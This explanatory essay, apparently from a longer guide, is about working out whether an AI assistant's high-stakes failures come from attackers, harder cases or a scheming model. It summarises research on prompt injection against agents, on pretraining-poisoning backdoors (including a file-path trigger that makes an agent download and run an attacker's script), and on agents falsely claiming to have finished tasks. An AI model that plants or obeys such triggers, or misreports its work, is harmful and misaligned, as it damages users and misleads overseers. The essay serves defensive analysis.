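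Most of the disagreement concerns the rise in *v* from 10% to 12%. In the company's records, unlike in the experiment, *v* may be higher for payments because attackers try harder there. If we also attribute this rise to attackers, they account for about 76% of the gap in one order and 74% in the other.

The order can sometimes reverse a conclusion. In *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026) compared deaths among men and women in 139 subsets of intensive-care data. They divided each gap into parts twice, once with men as the reference group and once with women, which is like changing the order here. With linear regression, at least one part of the gap changed sign in 27 subsets, but the reversal was statistically significant at the 5% level in only two.

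The same thing can happen with AI failures if payments are harder for the model but better defended. Suppose that *b* still rises from 0.1% to 0.3%, but *v* falls from 10% to 5%. Changing these rates before the attacked share raises the overall failure rate by 0.20 percentage points, because attacks are so rare that the rise in *b* outweighs the fall in *v*. Changing them after the attacked share lowers it by 0.06 points, because attacks are then common enough for the fall in *v* to matter more. Quintero and colleagues recommend always reporting both results.

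Any percentage from such a division also needs a margin of error. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) notes that many methods for explaining performance gaps don't provide one. A company that has seen only a few attacks on its recipe assistant can't know *v* there with any precision.

The arithmetic also doesn't prove causation. Attackers may have chosen the payments assistant partly because it was easier to fool, in which case the model's weakness caused some of the rise in the attacked share.

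### Studies that run part of the experiment

The closest study is by Lia and Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*. They gave 16 models tasks in a simulated set of apps for things like messages and payments. Each task had a clean version, up to four versions with one hazard each, and a version with all the hazards together. The hazards were:

- a message from someone other than the user, asking the agent to change the task
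- an instruction planted in a record
- a request that required changing something in an app outside the task
- an error that left it unclear whether the agent's last action had gone through

The average success rate fell from 69.5% in the clean versions to 31.3% with all the hazards present. Requests from people other than the user did the most damage overall, causing agents to lose 42.2% of the tasks. Such a request needn't come from an attacker, since a friend may want something the user doesn't. The ambiguous error did the most damage to the weaker models, though it involved no other person.

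The share of runs in which an agent falsely claimed to have finished a task or taken an action also rose, from 27.4% to 61.4%.

Lia and Dipta use a simple rule for attributing failures that a company could adopt. When a type of failure occurs with all the hazards present, they check which hazards also produce it alone. If exactly one does, they attribute the failure to that hazard. If none does, they record an interaction, and if several do, they don't attribute it to any single hazard. But they didn't vary the stakes, so their results can't show whether attacks or ordinary mishaps become more important as a task becomes more valuable.

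*Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026) also compares runs with and without an attack, across nine models and seven conditions (six defences and no defence). There are 40 runs of each combination, or 5,040 in total, but none of the comparisons concerns stakes. The 40 runs repeat the same setup with almost all randomness removed, so they show how stable a result is but can't replace 40 different cases.

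*When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) compares attacks on different industrial tasks. Injections succeeded 59.0% of the time in customs classification and 70.4% in quality inspection. The type of attack seemed to matter more than the task, and attempts to falsify information succeeded most often in every task. The study includes 3,000 runs with an attack but only 150 without. If *b* were 0.1%, those 150 runs would probably contain no failures. Like Zhang's customer-service benchmark, the study also compares kinds of work rather than levels of stakes.

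### When harm and profit come apart

The company could also look for cases where failure does great harm but benefits no outsider. If failures still rise with the harm in these cases, profit-seeking attackers can't be the reason. A hospital's internal dosing assistant that reads only the hospital's own records might be such a case.

The opposite case, where the attacker gains a lot and the user loses little, is also useful. *Who Pays the Price?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a planted product review that steers a shopping agent towards one seller. The user may still get an acceptable product, while competing sellers lose business. If failures are common in cases like this, that points to attackers, because a model that simply made more mistakes at high stakes wouldn't be expected to fail often when the user has little to lose.

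*SEAM* (2026) gives an example of harm that needn't profit anyone. An agent sometimes makes a booking that is unsafe for a woman who is 22 weeks pregnant, although an e-mail on its screen mentions the pregnancy. The DeepSeek model in the study took the harmful action in 82.3% of such cases, or 52.6% when it reasoned first. It ignored ordinary on-screen requirements unrelated to safety even more often, 100% of the time without reasoning and 92.6% with it.

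This test misleads when someone gains in a way the company hasn't considered. A competitor might profit from a hospital's bad publicity, and a saboteur may want the harm for its own sake. The test also can't distinguish a model that deceives strategically from one that fails because the cases are hard, unless the company knows whether the model had something to gain.

### Replaying a failure without the hostile text

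If the company finds hidden instructions in an invoice that its assistant wrongly approved, it can test whether they caused the approval by running the case again without them. Because models respond differently from run to run, it should run the case many times with the instructions and many times without. If the assistant approves the invoice in 60 of 100 runs with the instructions and in none of 100 without them, the instructions were almost certainly the cause. If it still approves the invoice in 55 of the runs without them, the attack made little difference.

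The rates in the four-group table are averages. By those rates, when an attacked payment fails, the chance that it would have failed anyway is about 2.5% (0.3/12). But if the invoice is a complicated kind that the assistant gets wrong 5% of the time without an attack, the chance is about 42% (5/12). *LongPIBench* (2026) therefore measures how often a model does what the attacker wants when there is no injection. One small model did so in 2% of e-mail summaries without an injection and in 79% under the most effective attack in that test.

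Some defences already replay an agent's steps as it works. *AttriGuard* (2026) describes one that, whenever an agent is about to use a tool, repeats the step with the same history but makes outside text less likely to be treated as commands. If the agent no longer tries to use the tool in the same way, the defence blocks the action. *AgentSentry* (2026) runs up to four versions of a step, with the user's request present or masked and the tool's output original or cleaned. If the agent would make a payment even when the request is masked, but not when the output is cleaned, something in the output is probably causing the payment.

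It can be hard to keep a replay identical to the original. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) took runs without an attack and inserted injections into the text the agent had read. In 85–89% of pairs, the result matched the real attacked prompt exactly. The rest differed because the agent had already started to act differently before the point of comparison.

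Deleting the hostile text also changes the length and layout of the document, which may affect the answer. The same researchers use harmless look-alikes for a related purpose. One is a message with the same format and signature as an attack, but it contains only a notice that a meeting has moved. Replacing the hostile text with a look-alike of this kind is a fairer comparison than deleting it.

The bigger problem is that investigators can only remove the hostile text they find. If they overlook it, the failure will recur in the replay and they will blame the model. Methods such as those in *TracLLM* (2025) and *AttnTrace* (2025) can help by searching a long input for the passages that led to a wrong answer, but only after someone notices that the answer is wrong.

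### Who gained, and when the failures began

Attacks usually favour specific people. If most of the company's wrong payments went to a few recently opened accounts, that points to fraud. Ordinary misreadings should result in some suppliers getting too much and others too little. A model deceiving people for its own purposes would presumably gain access, continued use or freedom from supervision.

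However, one supplier can benefit repeatedly by accident, for example because the assistant misreads its unusual invoice format. The company's records may also be skewed. Suppliers complain when they are underpaid and may keep quiet when they are overpaid, so a list of errors based on complaints will make fraud look rarer than it is.

It can also be unclear who gains and who loses from an attack. In 3,168 attacked runs of shopping agents, Wang and colleagues found that attacks on users succeeded about half the time but mostly left the user's shopping task intact. A user who got what he ordered might never report a problem. Nearly every attack on a user or seller also harmed the shopping platform. Wang and colleagues classify attacks by who is harmed, so a company would have to trace who profits separately.

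When failures rise suddenly just after someone publishes a new attack technique, the model's aims and the difficulty of the work are hard to credit as the cause, because more people can use the technique but the model hasn't changed. A model update at about the same time could also cause a rise, so the company should compare deployments that use the same model. If failures rise from 0.9% to 1.5% for payments, but only from 0.9% to 1.0% in a deployment that reads no outside text, the new technique may explain about 0.5 percentage points of the rise.

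If failures did not surge after a technique was published, that would prove little. Criminals may have used the technique long before publication, and developers often fix a weakness before the details come out. A surge can also be misleading, since publicity makes staff look harder for failures and tempts curious people to try the technique.

### Attackers who exploit the model's own weaknesses

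Many failures need both an attacker and a weakness in the model. In *ScamWorld* (2026), web agents tested on fraudulent sites often noticed that something was wrong. After raising a concern, they still went ahead in 328 of 1,433 cases that involved a payment (23%), but in only 3 of 360 that involved passwords, card details or access to a wallet (under 1%). Agents that went ahead usually cited the user's request, and some treated a spending limit as permission to pay unexpected fees, though these stated reasons may not be the real ones. Even so, a fraudster who knows this pattern will ask for a fee rather than a password.

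*Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes agents that carried out requests from almost anyone as long as the requests didn't look harmful, even if they did nothing for the agents' owners. An honest stranger might never cause trouble this way, but an attacker can break a harmful task into harmless-looking requests.

When a failure requires both an attack and a model vulnerable to it, removing either one prevents the failure. In the four-group table, about 74% of the gap would close if attackers were kept away from both deployments, or if the model failed no more often under attack than without one. It would therefore be wrong to hold attackers responsible for 74% of the gap and the model for only the remaining 26%.

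### Failures planted in training

An attacker can also create the weakness by publishing text that a developer later uses to train a model. The attacker aims to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the model's input contains a certain trigger.

In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, which reported the largest data-poisoning experiment up to that time. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Into the training data they mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents in which random text followed a trigger phrase.

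Models of every size produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise when trained on 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100. For the largest model, the 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the training text. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models much harder to poison.

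Anthropic says the team designed these backdoors to trigger low-stakes behaviour, in this case gibberish, and that it is unclear whether the finding holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. The team also didn't test whether the backdoors would survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024) had already reported that backdoors were more likely to persist in larger models, but Souly and colleagues note that those backdoors had not been planted in the initial training.

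Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, followed a more dangerous backdoor from initial training to a working agent. They poisoned 0.1% of the initial training text with documents stating that a trigger and a command belonged together. The trigger was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could occur naturally on Anthropic's computers. The command downloads a script from the attacker and runs it on the user's machine. The researchers then trained the models into agents using only clean data.

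The largest agent, with 4 billion parameters, issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of test requests containing such a path. The figure was 51.9% for the middle-sized agent and 13.1% for the smallest. None of the agents issued the command on an ordinary set of test requests. The attack still sometimes worked when the poison was only 0.0005% of the text, or about 500,000 tokens, close to the amount in the earlier study.

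Backdoors like this can defeat most of the tests described above. The case contains no hostile text to remove, so a replay would repeat the failure and make the model seem to be the cause. The attack also happens long before the failure, so its timing is no clue. If an attacker chose a trigger that appears mainly in large contracts, the assistant could be honest about small invoices and deceptive about large ones, as a scheming model would be. An investigator who didn't know about the trigger would count these failures in *b*, although an outsider had caused them.

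### Whether the simpler explanation should win

There is good reason to look for an attack first. Fraudsters certainly exist, and an attack can explain a failure without assuming that the model has aims of its own, which are hard to establish.

Simplicity alone isn't a good reason to prefer attackers over ordinary mistakes as the explanation. Attacks can explain the failures without assuming that the model has goals, but so can the idea that high-stakes cases are harder. The attacker explanation also assumes that attackers can see which systems are valuable, gain more from them, and increase their efforts faster than defences improve.

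Evidence about a particular failure can easily outweigh a general preference for one explanation. Suppose the company starts out thinking that an attacker is ten times as likely as the model to have caused a false statement. It then removes the hidden text, and the model makes the same false statement in most replays. If that result is 50 times as likely when the model is the cause as when an attacker is, the odds become five to one that the model caused the statement.

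The explanations can also be true together. In the four-group table, the attacked share rises 500-fold and *b* triples. Even if attackers were shown to cause most of the gap, the model would still fail three times as often at high stakes when nobody is attacking it.

### What a good record at low stakes predicts

Companies often give an assistant more responsibility after it has done simple work well. How well that record predicts its performance on higher-stakes work depends on why failures rise with the stakes.

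If attackers cause the higher failure rate, a good record mostly shows how the assistant behaves when nobody is attacking it. When 0.01% of recipe cases are attacked, 10,000 cases include only one attack on average. The company would learn more about how the assistant handles attacks from a few hundred deliberate ones.

If the assistant fails more often in high-stakes cases because they are harder, the company can learn quite a lot from the record by sorting it by difficulty. In the earlier example, the assistant misjudged 5% of complicated invoices, and 2% of small invoices were complicated. A record of 10,000 small invoices would therefore include about 200 complicated ones, of which the assistant would have misjudged about ten. That is enough for a rough forecast of how it will do on large invoices, whereas its overall error rate of 0.2% would be badly misleading.

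Even a long clean record is almost no evidence that a model is safe if the model is strategic or has a backdoor whose trigger never came up. Hu and colleagues trained poisoned 4-billion-parameter agents that got 11.5% of ordinary commands exactly right, compared with 11.9% for an unpoisoned one, so users would have seen no sign of the problem in normal use.

### Training, permissions or monitoring

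More training is the natural remedy for hard or unfamiliar cases, and it can also help a model resist injections, but it is less dependable against backdoors. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened one of their backdoors. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, however, the attack worked on 92.0% of requests after the first stage of clean training and 92.7% after the last. Filtering the data before training might help more, but the poisoned documents in that experiment looked like ordinary technical writing.

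Restricting an assistant's permissions works whatever the cause of a failure. A payment limit, for example, holds whether the assistant was attacked, confused or scheming. But restricting permissions can't stop the assistant from making false statements, which may be easier for attackers to get than harmful actions. In the *BrowseSafe++* tests, adaptive attacks on Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded 40.57% of the time when the attacker only wanted to change the agent's answer, and 7.90% when the attacker wanted the agent to change something in an application. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 81.43% and 28.52%.

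Monitoring should work especially well against a strategic model, because it makes deception less attractive. In the earlier example, increasing the chance of getting caught from 10% to 50% would raise the gain needed to make deception worthwhile from 10 units to 90. Anonymous attackers have less to fear from getting caught, although monitoring can still reveal their methods. A monitor is little help with hard cases unless it judges them more accurately than the assistant does.

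If the monitor is another language model, it may share the assistant's weaknesses. On 28% of the tasks in the same tests, attackers eventually succeeded against all seven agents. They developed their attacks on each agent separately, though, so fooling two models with one piece of text may be harder.

A remedy for one cause can also make another worse. *SEAM* reports that a warning stopped the harmful action when it was in the user's instruction, but often failed when the same sentence appeared in an e-mail on the screen. A company might therefore copy important facts from incoming e-mails into the assistant's instructions. That could prevent many honest mistakes, but it would also let anyone who can e-mail the company write part of those instructions.
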